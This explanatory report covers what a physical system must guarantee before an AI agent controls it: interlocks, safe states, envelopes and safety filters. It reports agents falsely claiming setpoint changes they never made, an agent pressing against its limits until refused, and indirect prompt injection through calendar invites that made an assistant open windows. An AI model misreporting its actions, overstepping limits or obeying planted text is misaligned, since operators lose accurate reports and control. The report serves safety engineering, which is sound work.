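# What a physical system must guarantee before an AI agent may control it

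## What does it mean to let an agent control a physical system?

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without waiting for a person to approve each step. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on text that produces text, and most act only on other software, such as by editing files, sending messages or filling in web forms. Some now also act on equipment, with commands that open a valve, start a pump or change the temperature of a room. A wrong command may injure someone or break a machine, and restoring a backup can't undo that harm.

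Whether to let an agent control a physical system depends partly on the agent and partly on the system. An *eligibility criterion* is a property that the system must be shown to have before anyone gives an agent control of it. Engineers developed most of the relevant ideas for ordinary automation, long before language models, and a room heater is enough to explain them.

### The control loop

An electric heater with a thermostat is a simple control loop. A *sensor* measures the air temperature. A *controller*, here a small circuit in the thermostat, compares the measurement with the *setpoint*, the target temperature, say 20 °C. If the room is colder than that, the controller signals the *actuator*, the part that acts on the physical world, which here is the heating element and the relay that switches it. Once the sensor shows that the air has warmed enough, the controller switches the element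 off. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same arrangement with control valves, breakers, switches and motors as the actuators. A typical industrial system contains many such loops.

The loop is *closed* because the result feeds back into the next decision. A heater on a timer runs in an *open* loop because it heats for an hour whatever the temperature. A heater with only an on-off switch is under manual control.

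Loops can also be nested, with one loop supplying the setpoint for the next. In an office building, a supervisory controller might lower the target for every room at ten in the evening, while each room's own controller keeps the room at the last target it received. NIST gives cycle times for these loops that range from milliseconds to minutes. Many proposals for language-model control put the agent in the slow outer loop and leave the fast inner loop unchanged.

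### From field devices to business networks

*Operational technology* is the collective name for the computers and networks that monitor and run physical processes. Engineers commonly sort it into the levels of the Purdue model, which CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, also use in their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology. For the heating of a large building the levels look roughly like this:

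- Level 0 holds the field devices, such as temperature sensors, valves and heaters.
- Level 1 holds the local controllers, including programmable logic controllers, the rugged small computers that run most industrial loops.
- Level 2 supervises one process or area, and has the screens on which operators watch it and change setpoints.
- Level 3 covers the whole site, with the database of past measurements and the software for planning maintenance.
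- Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks: accounts, email, energy purchasing.

According to the agencies, language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from lower levels, while levels 0 to 3 use narrower predictive models. An agent that changes setpoints departs from this pattern because its commands end up at level 1 or level 0, even though the model may run in a data centre far from the site. The owner can install a check at each level on the way down, but the connection can also break at any of them.

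Connecting an agent to physical equipment would once have been hard because older control systems ran on isolated networks with proprietary protocols. According to NIST, cheap, standard Ethernet, internet and wireless devices have been replacing those systems, which makes remote access easier and leaves the equipment less isolated.

### Five levels of authority

"Control" can mean very different things, so it helps to fix how much an agent may do. The scale below has five authority levels.

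| Authority level | What the agent may do | With the room heater |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See measurements and equipment status | Reports that the room is at 17 °C and the element has run for six hours |
| Advise | Recommend an action to a person | Suggests 18 °C overnight; the occupant turns the dial, or leaves it |
| Change setpoints | Give a conventional controller a new target | Lowers the target from 20 to 18 °C; the thermostat still switches the element |
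| Drive actuators directly | Operate valves, motors, heaters or pumps itself | Switches the element on and off, with no thermostat in between |
| Rewrite control logic | Change the program that the controller runs | Deletes the line that stops the heating at 25 °C |

Letting an agent control actuators directly is riskier than letting it change only setpoints. Suppose the agent's connection drops for ten minutes. If the agent sets only the thermostat's target, the thermostat keeps holding the last one and the occupant notices nothing. If the agent switches the heating element directly, the element stays in its last commanded state, and if that was "on", the room keeps getting hotter. Du and Chan (2026) build their survey of the field, *Large Language Models in the Loop*, around this difference. They recommend that the language model act as a slow supervisor, revising targets every few seconds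 or minutes, while a fast conventional controller with proven stability does the regulating. If a call to the model fails, the old target only stays in force for longer.

*ThermoLLM* (2026), a simulation study, illustrates setpoint authority. Every 15 minutes, a language model plans heating and cooling setpoints for five zones of a building over the next 75 minutes, and the software applies only the first step of the plan. It first checks that each heating setpoint is between 12 and 23.25 °C, each cooling setpoint is between 23.25 and 30 °C, and the heating setpoint is below the cooling setpoint. If the model's answer fails the check or never arrives, a rule-based controller takes over immediately, without a second request to the model. A simpler controller that takes over in this way is called a *fallback controller*.

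Researchers have also tried the higher levels. *From Detection to Action* (2026) mentions an earlier system by Vyas and Mercangöz in which several language-model agents read sensors and adjusted actuators in real time for an industrial temperature-control task. At the level of control logic, the quantum computing company QuEra had an agent develop a controller for its lasers through the interface in Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* of August 2026.

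The risk of letting an agent control a system depends on the stakes as well as the agent's authority. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong et al., 2026) reviews 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and sorts them on a four-step scale that accounts for both. At the first step, the model gives advice and a person decides. At the second, the model writes drafts and a person reviews them. At the third, the model issues commands without approval in low-risk settings, and at the fourth it does so where the commands directly affect safety, such as an emergency boiler shutdown. No study in the review had reached the fourth step. Agents with the same authority can rank differently on this scale, since changing the setpoint of an office is a minor matter, while the same kind of command sent to a refrigerator full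 of vaccines could spoil them all.

### Agents already connected to equipment

The most ambitious industrial example uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error against a score, rather than a language model. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced on 29 October that several of its AI agents were directly and autonomously controlling acid gas removal at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa trained and tested the agents on a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases, and connected them through the existing production control system so that the safety functions already in the plant would protect it.

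Commercial agents for buildings spread in the autumn of 2026. The software company Willow released agents for what it calls "supervised, autonomous action", and they are live in the buildings of Fortune 100 companies in 47 countries, according to Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026). Three weeks later, Honeywell introduced Forge Cognition, whose agents coordinate actions across a site's existing systems. A pilot is under way at an NVIDIA campus, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026).

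These are trade-press accounts of product launches, and a phrase like "supervised, autonomous action" could describe several of the authority levels above. There is much less published field evidence. Of the 66 peer-reviewed studies that Neubauer and colleagues found up to March 2026, four were pilots in real buildings and none reported sustained use. The strongest result comes from a real office where a language model chose the temperature settings, using overhead heat maps, sensor data and feedback from the occupants. Over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks, the energy saving was 47.9% when the model worked alone. But this was one programme in an office, where a bad decision only makes people less comfortable and wastes some electricity, so it is weak evidence for how a model would perform in a boiler room.

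### The vocabulary of safety

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a heating element hot enough to set a curtain alight. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It includes a cut-out that must switch off an overheating element, but not a metal grille that keeps the curtain away from the element, because the grille is a passive barrier.

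The *safe operating envelope* is the set of conditions within which the system can be kept from causing harm. For the heater, this would include limits on the temperature of the element and of the room, and perhaps on how long the element may run without a break. An *interlock* is a mechanism that blocks or stops an action unless a safety condition holds, regardless of the command. Many heaters contain one, a metal strip that bends as it gets hot and breaks the circuit. The strip has no network connection, so no message can prevent it from bending.

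The *safe state* is the condition to put a system in when nobody can control it properly anymore. For the heater, that normally means off, but in an empty house in January, turning it off could let the water pipes freeze. Large plants often have a separate safety system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, to put the plant in its safe state. NIST explains that such a system is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in them does not also disable the protection.

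### Competence, authorisation and tolerance of error

People easily confuse three questions about agents and equipment: whether the agent is competent, meaning it usually chooses the right action; whether it is authorised, meaning someone entitled to give it permission has done so; and whether the system stays safe if the agent is wrong.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, while a weak model can hold broad credentials. Authorisation does not make a command sensible either. If an agent with a valid login asks for 30 °C in a nursery, the login check will pass, because it establishes only who sent the command. Even an excellent agent can cause harm if its measurements are misleading. If the heater's sensor has fallen off the wall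 onto a cold window sill, where it reads 12 °C, an agent with no other information will call for more heat and overheat the room without making any error of reasoning. An eligibility criterion therefore has to settle the question Zhu and Cai ask of robots and laboratories, which is whether failure is bounded "when the model or instrument is wrong".

Du and Chan show mathematically what a bound would involve. The agent's setpoint is θ = θ\* + δ, where θ\* is the setpoint an ideal supervisor would have chosen and δ is the agent's error. If the controller's output u changes by at most L for every unit of change in the setpoint, the error in the output satisfies |Δu| ≤ L·|δ|. For example, if a thermostat adds 500 watts for each degree the room is below the setpoint, a setpoint two degrees too high adds at most 1,000 watts. Provided the inner loop can absorb disturbances of that size, the whole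 system stays near its intended behaviour.

The weak point of the argument is δ, because nothing in a language model guarantees that it is small. Du and Chan assume that large errors are improbable, but they allow that the probability may fall slowly as the errors grow, and they offer the argument as a design template rather than a theorem. A check on the equipment's side can at least guarantee that δ is finite. With the heating limits in *ThermoLLM*, the accepted setpoint can never be more than 11.25 degrees from the right one, even if the model produces nonsense, as long as the right one is within the range. Whether an error of 11.25 degrees is tolerable depends on the building and its occupants.

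Zhu and Cai propose a general rule called *justified delegation*. An agent should receive wider scope only where there is evidence that the configured system is competent, respects a bounded authorisation, makes its results and side effects visible, and returns to a safe state when its assumptions fail. They call this a heuristic, and it sets no threshold at which, for example, control of actuators becomes acceptable. Under this rule, much of the evidence has to come from outside the model.

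A physical system must meet six conditions before an agent may control it. It accepts only commands within fixed bounds, so a request for 200 °C has no effect. It enforces its safe operating envelope continuously, not just when a command arrives, because commands that are each permissible can still cause harm in combination. Its interlocks work independently of the agent, and the agent cannot alter or disable them. It has a defined safe state that it can reach without the agent's help. A person can override the agent at any moment, even while the agent keeps sending commands. Finally, it records what the agent ordered and what the equipment then did. How demanding each condition is depends on the hazard and the agent's level of authority. The system needs hardly any of these protections if the agent only reads the thermometer, but if the agent may rewrite the thermostat's program, the system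 needs a cut-out that does not depend on that program.

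## Can a reliable agent or a human supervisor replace guarantees from the device?

Neither an agent that hardly ever gives a dangerous command nor a person who approves each command can replace guarantees from the device where one wrong command can injure someone within seconds. Both look cheaper than building protection into the equipment, and both can reduce how often that protection has to act. Human approval may be enough for a slow process whose mistakes are easy to see and reverse.

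### Experiments on real equipment

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), language models directly controlled two small laboratory heaters. The task was to hold their average temperature at a target while a fan blew constantly on one of them to imitate a fault. One call to the model proposed a power for each heater. Further calls checked whether the proposal would bring the temperature closer to the target and whether each power was between 0 and 0.3 watts, and sent bad proposals back for revision. After a fixed number of rounds, the software applied the best proposal it had.

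On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 was off target by 1.03 degrees on average, against 0.76 for a PID controller, the standard kind of industrial feedback controller. In a simulation of the same rig, GPT-3.5 was off by 0.62 degrees and the PID controller by 0.21. The newer GPT-4o did worse than both, at 0.82. Speed was a bigger problem than accuracy, because a decision on the real rig took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The heaters kept running in the meantime, so the temperatures had already changed by the time a revised proposal arrived. The rig had a single target and slow dynamics, and the models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about chemical plants or current agents.

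*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) tested newer models on a more realistic system, an air-handling plant of the kind that supplies industrial dry rooms. The plant is built from commercial equipment under a programmable logic controller, and several research groups use it daily. The agents could change one setpoint per run, and a separate layer of software checked every command. In 12 of 14 live runs, the agents brought the temperature or the dew point (a measure of humidity) into its target band. The dew point reached its band in all eight attempts, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. The chamber temperature reached its band in four of six attempts, after about an hour. The other two runs began with an unusually warm chamber, so they don't show whether the target was within reach.

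Fourteen runs on one plant are too few to estimate how often a rare failure happens. But Joo and Kim recorded every command, including the refused ones, and compared that record with the agents' reports. That makes their study the best available source on how such agents fail.

### Four ways for a command to go wrong

An agent can give a harmful command because its information about the equipment is false, because it draws a wrong conclusion from correct information, because an outsider has planted an instruction in the text it reads, or because it pursues its goal past a limit. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

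The heater sensor that has fallen onto a cold window sill gives false information. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the term *silent failure* for an autonomous system that acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong, incomplete or physically impossible picture of the world. The software keeps running normally, so there may be no sign of trouble until something moves. An action that turns out to be harmless also counts if the evidence at the time was too poor to justify it.

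Or illustrates this with a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second. It covers 0.30 metres before its brakes respond and another 0.45 while braking, so with a safety margin of 0.20 it needs 0.95 metres. A pallet blocks the sensors' view, so they can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, but an out-of-date map shows an open aisle. The instruction is harmless and the speed is within the robot's normal range, so a check on either would pass, even though the robot is going too fast to stop within the confirmed distance and keep its safety margin.

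Joo and Kim observed something similar on their live plant. In one run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the controller. Twice it retrieved the real setpoint, which had not changed, and attributed the difference to the plant. In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported changes that never happened. With the open-weight model GLM-5.2, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims in a run had no support in the data available at that point. With the closed model gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data at every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. Unsupported claims aren't necessarily false, but an agent that plans its next step from them is relying on information that may be wrong.

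An agent sometimes sends the wrong command even when its measurements are correct. In the heater experiment, a model split the power equally between the two heaters without regard to their temperatures, and overheated the one that was already hotter. Another calculation left out heat loss, and the model predicted a rise of 3.7 degrees between the third and the thirtieth second of the forecast, where the physical equations gave 0.5.

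*From Detection to Action*, a set of simulations of agents recovering from plant faults, gives a more systematic example. When a pump in a mixing plant was wearing out, GPT-4o-mini switched on everything the recovery plan required, but it often also switched on the worn pump, which the plan excluded. Of its 184 activations, 71 were unnecessary. The newer GPT-4.1-mini made no such mistakes, so better models help with this kind of error.

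A planted instruction can misdirect even a capable agent. Language models receive both instructions and data as text, and they may treat a sentence in a document as an order from the user. Security researchers call this attack *indirect prompt injection*. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios, some of which reached physical devices, on assistants that run on Google's Gemini. The attacks used ordinary material such as emails, shared documents and calendar invitations. According to Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025), text in an invitation could make the assistant open windows and turn off lights in a home. The assistant had the household's permission to operate those devices, so a login check would not have stopped the attack.

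The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risks to users. They told Google, which introduced defences that the researchers estimated could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. The defences are in the assistant, though, so someone who gets around them has the same access to the windows as before. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that industrial agents are open to the same attack once they read maintenance notes, alarm messages or manuals. Attackers can use agents too. In an isolated laboratory, the consulting firm Booz Allen found that AI models could find their way through unfamiliar industrial systems and move equipment within minutes, as Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*.

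Finally, an agent may try to get past a limit because it blocks the agent's goal. In Joo and Kim's plant, the safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the agent had no permission to change in that run, nine exceeded the total change allowed and one was too large a step. The agents knew the goal but not the limits, so they could discover a limit only by running into it. Eleven of the refused commands concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. In one run, however, the agent had already reached the limit on total change and kept asking for more, until five refusals in a row ended the run. Even without malice, an agent that knows how a plant works will try every control that could help it reach its target, including those the owner wanted it to leave alone.

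### Proving reliability by testing

Suppose an owner wants to rely on the agent alone and therefore needs evidence that it causes fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. This is the most lenient limit that IEC 61508, the main international standard on functional safety, sets for protection that works continuously.

If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the tester needs a failure-free period long enough that an agent with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3. Showing that the rate is below one failure in a given number of hours therefore takes about three times that many hours without a failure. Ladkin (2013) confirmed this rule of thumb in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a discussion among safety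 engineers.

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one installation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |

A single dangerous failure during the test raises the middle figure to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, concludes that statistical testing can't feasibly establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. It reaches the same conclusion for fault-tolerant software, which combines several separately written programs, so having a second agent check the first is unlikely to avoid the problem.

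The owner could test many copies at once. A hundred identical installations would accumulate 300,000 hours in 125 days. But the hours count only if the conditions match those in which the agent will later work, and testing a hundred installations through a mild winter would reveal little about how the agent handles a burst pipe. The test is also circular, because if the agent controls a hundred dangerous machines, something else has to protect people from it until the trial is over. The owner could avoid this by letting the agent only recommend commands while a conventional controller runs the plant, but then the test wouldn't show how the agent copes with the consequences of its own actions.

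Updates make matters worse. IEC 61508 accepts arguments from a long record of operation, usually called *proven in use* (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020), but the record applies only to the version that produced it. According to *Certified Control* (2021), self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, and any change to the code invalidates the statistics. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that data from an earlier version of a machine learning model probably can't support a claim about a new one, because nobody can explain the models well enough to say what has stayed the same. An agent that uses a cloud model may not even keep the same version for the 125 days, since providers can change a model without notice.

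Throwing away the whole record after each update may be too strict. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* treats the old and new versions as having different but related failure rates, so experience with one can provide some evidence about the other. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the rates are related, and the owner needs evidence of that too.

Aviation provides the best counterargument, since aircraft carry passengers long before anyone has flown enough hours to prove them safe for their whole service life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains why this can be reasonable. Careful design and inspection first give some confidence that the software has no faults. Test flights, perhaps a thousand of them, then justify the first six months of service with a few aircraft. If those months go well, they become evidence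 for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. An owner could introduce an agent in the same way, starting on a few sites with little authority.

This reasoning depends on the confidence at the start. *Safety Case Templates* makes the same point in statistical terms, stating that strong prior confidence could reduce the amount of testing to something feasible. Engineers can inspect a short control program line by line, but they have no comparable way to inspect a language model, so the prior confidence has to come from somewhere else. Planted instructions add another problem, because an attacker chooses their timing and wording. Failures then no longer occur randomly at a constant rate, and years of operation without failure don't show how the agent will respond to a new planted instruction.

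Testing is much more useful when the device has its own protection. Suppose the agent gives a dangerous command once per 1,000 hours, and an interlock fails to stop one such command in 100. Harm then occurs once per 100,000 hours, which is the original target. The owner can demonstrate the agent's rate in about four months of testing and the interlock's rate with about 300 successful trials. This works only if the interlock covers the hazard and whatever misleads the agent doesn't also disable the interlock.

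### Certifying the agent

A certificate could make testing more systematic. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes one for office agents in finance and healthcare. The owner first specifies what the agent may do, in which subject areas, which rules it must never break, which regulations apply and how independently it may act. Software then generates test scenarios, including attempts to trick the agent, from a structured description of the industry and its regulations. The certificate covers one version of the agent and gives a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. Agents that may act more independently are tested on more scenarios and need a higher pass mark, and this approach would also work well for the authority levels for equipment.

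Such tests catch mistakes that no interlock would detect. At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent in shadow mode, where its decisions had no effect, to screen new customers against a list of people under UN sanctions. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches, because a configuration rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. In a factory, an agent might confuse two pumps with similar labels and send the wrong pump commands that are all within the limits.

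Simulation testing leaves gaps in coverage. In a pilot with 1,800 scenarios, the proposed method covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, against 33.1% for a common method that builds tests around imaginary users. More than half of the requirements still had no test, even though regulations are written down, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a boiler room can go wrong. Tuan and Sanyal also acknowledge that simulation gives statistical evidence rather than a guarantee.

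Language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for the safety of robots and similar systems, expect advanced models for physical tasks to recognise simulated surroundings too. If they do, good behaviour in the simulator would be poor evidence about behaviour in the plant. So far there are no measurements of this in physical systems.

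For updates, Vyas and colleagues recommend fixing the model version, recording it with every decision, and replaying a library of past faults whenever the version changes. The new agent passes if an external check accepts its actions, even if its answers are worded differently from the old agent's. The replay quickly shows whether an update has broken something that used to work, but it can't restore a record of 300,000 hours.

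### Checking each plan in simulation

The owner can test every plan just before the equipment carries it out, instead of certifying the agent once. In *From Detection to Action*, the agent's plan first goes to a *digital twin*, a simulation of the plant that starts from the plant's current state. Fixed rules compare the simulated outcome with the plant's limits. If the plan fails, the agent receives the reasons and tries again. After too many failures, a fallback takes over.

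Simulation can expose errors that simpler checks miss. For example, a target temperature may be within the permitted range but unreachable because the cooling valve is already fully open. One simulated fault involved a stirred-tank reactor, a vessel in which chemicals react and give off heat. Deposits gradually blocked the transfer of heat, and the temperature rose even with the cooling at its maximum. The successful plan was to feed in less material, which lowered both the heat and the output.

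With GPT-4.1-mini, the system succeeded in all 60 runs on the mixing plant and in 28 of 30 on the reactor. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 51 runs on the mixing plant and 23 on the reactor. The difference was greatest when the reactor's cooling valve was stuck almost closed. GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable plan every time, usually after about two corrections, while GPT-4o-mini did so in only four of ten runs. A run counted as a failure if the fallback had to take over, so a failure doesn't mean that the reactor overheated.

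The check stopped many bad plans but could not produce good ones. When GPT-4o-mini's first plan for the stuck valve failed, no later attempt succeeded. Vyas and Mercangöz saw something similar in a separate planning exercise, where models mostly proposed failed routes again despite instructions to avoid them. A system that relies on simulation therefore still needs a fallback that works without the agent.

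It also needs an accurate simulator. The digital twin can test a plan only against faults that somebody has modelled, but an owner would most want help with new kinds of fault. If a sensor is wrong, the simulation starts from the wrong state and may approve a plan that doesn't suit the real plant. Runs on the reactor took about 50 seconds on average, which is acceptable only for a slow process. Within those limits, this is the most convincing of the substitutes, largely because the decision no longer rests with the language model. The guarantee comes from outside the agent, and it holds only if the agent has no other way to reach the equipment.

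### Asking a person first

Human approval works only if the person can notice the request, understand the state of the plant, decide and reply early enough for the plant to respond before harm occurs. A reactor that is 10 degrees below a dangerous temperature and warming by 2 degrees a minute will reach that temperature in five minutes. If the agent takes 50 seconds to prepare a plan and the cooling takes two minutes to have an effect, the operator has about two minutes. That may be enough for someone sitting at the screen, but not for someone who has to walk over from another building. Or's warehouse robot would cross its 0.8 metres of clear floor in two-thirds of a second, so no one could approve its movements one by one.

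The number of requests matters too. An agent that revises a building's setpoints every 15 minutes, as in *ThermoLLM*, makes 96 proposals a day. One person supervising 20 such buildings would receive a request every 45 seconds around the clock. The load is less even in an emergency, because one fault can set off many alarms at once, when the operator most needs time to think.

People also get worse at checking a system that is usually right. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a laboratory study in which volunteers carried out flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They had to catch the faults that the automation missed. They caught far fewer when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied, but they did well when watching the engines was their only task. A busy supervisor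 may therefore become less likely to catch an agent's rare mistakes as the agent becomes more reliable.

Supervisors can also lose skill. Alt and colleagues point to the "ironies of automation", an old observation that when a machine takes over people's work, they lose the practical understanding they need to step in. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to help them find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the decline, and a plant operator's work is different. But the decline appeared within months, and an operator may go years between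 serious faults.

Even an attentive expert can approve a bad command if the request is misleading. A supervisor who relied on the messages from Joo and Kim's agent would have believed that it had changed the setpoint five times. The approval screen should therefore show measurements and past commands directly from the equipment, with the agent's explanation beside them. Joo and Kim similarly conclude that the safety layer's log should count as the account of what happened.

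Approval also can't prevent harm caused by inaction. A supervisor can reject a bad proposal but can't approve one that the agent never makes, such as opening a cooling valve. The equipment must also either stay safe while waiting for an answer or take a protective action automatically when nobody replies.

Approval does work where effects are slow, reversible and visible. In Joo and Kim's plant, for example, the chamber temperature changes by only 0.15 to 0.2 degrees for each degree of change in the supply air, and takes hours to settle. Independent sensors show the result, and restoring the old setpoint undoes the change. The occupants of an office at 17 °C will likewise complain long before anyone comes to harm. A refrigerator full of vaccines also warms slowly and has a thermometer, but cooling it again doesn't repair a spoiled vaccine. A supervisor's approval is therefore useful only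 until the temperature reaches the storage limit, beyond which the refrigerator needs protection that acts whether or not anyone is watching.

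## How is a safe operating envelope set and enforced?

An engineer sets a safe operating envelope by identifying the harm to prevent, finding the physical limit at which it could begin, and working back to the last moment when the equipment can still respond in time. A monitor outside the agent then checks every command against this envelope and keeps checking the state of the equipment between commands. The calculation takes a few lines for a tank of hot water, but it is harder with several actuators or uncertain measurements, and some hazards have no numerical limit to start from.

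### From a permitted range to a cut-off point

The simplest envelope is a permitted range for each command, like the setpoint limits in *ThermoLLM*. The safety layer in Joo and Kim's air-handling plant first checks whether the agent may write to the setpoint, whether the value is in range, and whether a person has recently changed something on the plant. It then checks the size of the step, the hourly and cumulative change, and the time since the previous change. If every check passes, it writes the value and reads it back.

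These checks mostly concern commands, but a command's effect depends on the state of the equipment. For example, a tank with a 100 kW electric heater might hold 1,000 kg of water that must never exceed 95 °C. Full power is harmless at 40 °C but dangerous at 94 °C, so no fixed power limit can both allow fast heating and prevent overheating.

Warming one kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.19 kilojoules. At full power the temperature therefore rises by 100 / (1,000 × 4.19) = 0.024 °C a second, or 1.4 °C a minute. Suppose that a change in power takes two minutes to affect the water. After the cut-off, the water warms by another 2.9 °C, so the monitor has to cut the power at about 92 °C. If the sensor may be 1 °C out, it has to act at about 91 °C. In general,

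T_cut = T_max − e − P·τ / (m·c)

where e is the largest sensor error, P the power, τ the delay, m the mass of water and c its heat capacity.

| Assumptions | Rise after cut-off | Cut-off point |
|---|---|---|
| Full tank, exact sensor | 2.9 °C | 92.1 °C |
| Full tank, sensor up to 1 °C out | 2.9 °C | 91.1 °C |
| Half-full tank, sensor up to 1 °C out | 5.7 °C | 88.3 °C |
| Full tank, sensor up to 1 °C out, delay of 30 seconds | 0.7 °C | 93.3 °C |

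The model is wrong if the designer assumed a full tank of 1,000 kg and someone has drained half of it. A cut-off at 91.1 °C then lets the water reach almost 97 °C, even with an exact sensor. The mistake could go unnoticed for years, because the model's predictions are accurate as long as the tank is full. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on the physical world, warns that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid.

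The designer can base the calculation on the least water the tank may hold during heating, and add a level switch that stops the heater below that amount. Small errors are less of a problem. According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), a system under disturbances can still stay within a relaxed version of its safe set, so a limited error pushes it only a limited distance past the boundary. The designer can compensate by moving the boundary inwards, but only if someone knows how large the error can get.

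### Harmful combinations and rapid switching

A list of permitted commands would not stop a lift from moving with its doors open, because opening the doors and moving are each allowed on their own. The rule has to link the two, so that the doors open only when the lift is standing still and the lift moves only when the doors are shut. The tank has a similar problem if a pump circulates the water. With the heater on and the pump off, water could boil around the element while a sensor at the far end still shows 70 °C.

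Switching equipment too often can also damage it. A large electric motor draws several times its normal current when it starts, which heats the windings. An agent that stops and starts the motor every ten seconds may burn it out, even if both commands are permitted. The usual remedy is a minimum time between starts.

Both rules work like the tank's cut-off if the system's state includes everything that matters for safety, such as the position of the doors or the time since the last start. An envelope is then a set of states rather than a list of commands.

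### States from which the system can stay safe

A safe operating envelope must exclude states in which nothing bad has happened yet but harm can no longer be prevented. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no driver could prevent the crash. The tank at 94 °C after several minutes of full power is also outside the envelope, because heat already on its way to the water will take it past 95 °C.

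The safe set contains only states from which the system can avoid harm indefinitely. A set is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, some available command keeps the system inside. For the car, with distance d to the wall, speed v and maximum braking a, the condition is d ≥ v²/(2a), so that the car can still stop in time. The largest control invariant set within the allowed states is the best envelope possible with that equipment, so enlarging it would take stronger brakes rather than better driving.

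Finding the set is easy for a car or a tank, but quickly becomes impractical for systems with many interacting variables. Engineers then settle for a smaller set that they can prove safe, which rules out some harmless states. Alternatively, they choose a recovery manoeuvre in advance, such as full braking, and have the monitor simulate it from the current state. If the simulated car stops before the wall, the state is safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that this method works better when the surroundings change, but the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends.

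### The barrier condition and the safety filter

A monitor that waits for the edge of the safe set and then cuts the power protects the tank, but abruptly. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler response. It is a number h that measures the remaining margin, positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A command is acceptable if

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin would change under that command, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. In words, the margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and not at all once it has gone. A system that starts inside the set and always meets the condition therefore never leaves it. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves this for a closely related form of the condition.

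For the tank, h must account for the two-minute delay. Let F be the temperature the water will reach from the heat already ordered, and let h = 95 − F, ignoring sensor error. If α(h) is 0.5h per minute, F may rise by half the remaining margin each minute. When the agent asks for full power, the results are as follows.

| Predicted temperature F | Margin h | Highest permitted rise | Power applied |
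|---|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 5 °C | 2.5 °C a minute | 100 kW |
| 93 °C | 2 °C | 1.0 °C a minute | 70 kW |
| 94 °C | 1 °C | 0.5 °C a minute | 35 kW |
| 95 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C a minute | 0 kW |

A program that changes commands in this way is a *safety filter*. It lets a safe command through and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one:

u_safe = the u in U that minimises ‖u − u_agent‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

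where U contains the commands that the actuators can carry out. With one heater, this only means turning the power down to the limit. With several actuators, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step, and "nearest" depends on how the designer weighs, say, a kilowatt of heating against a litre of flow. The agent's purpose doesn't enter the formula, so the nearest safe command may be useless for the task.

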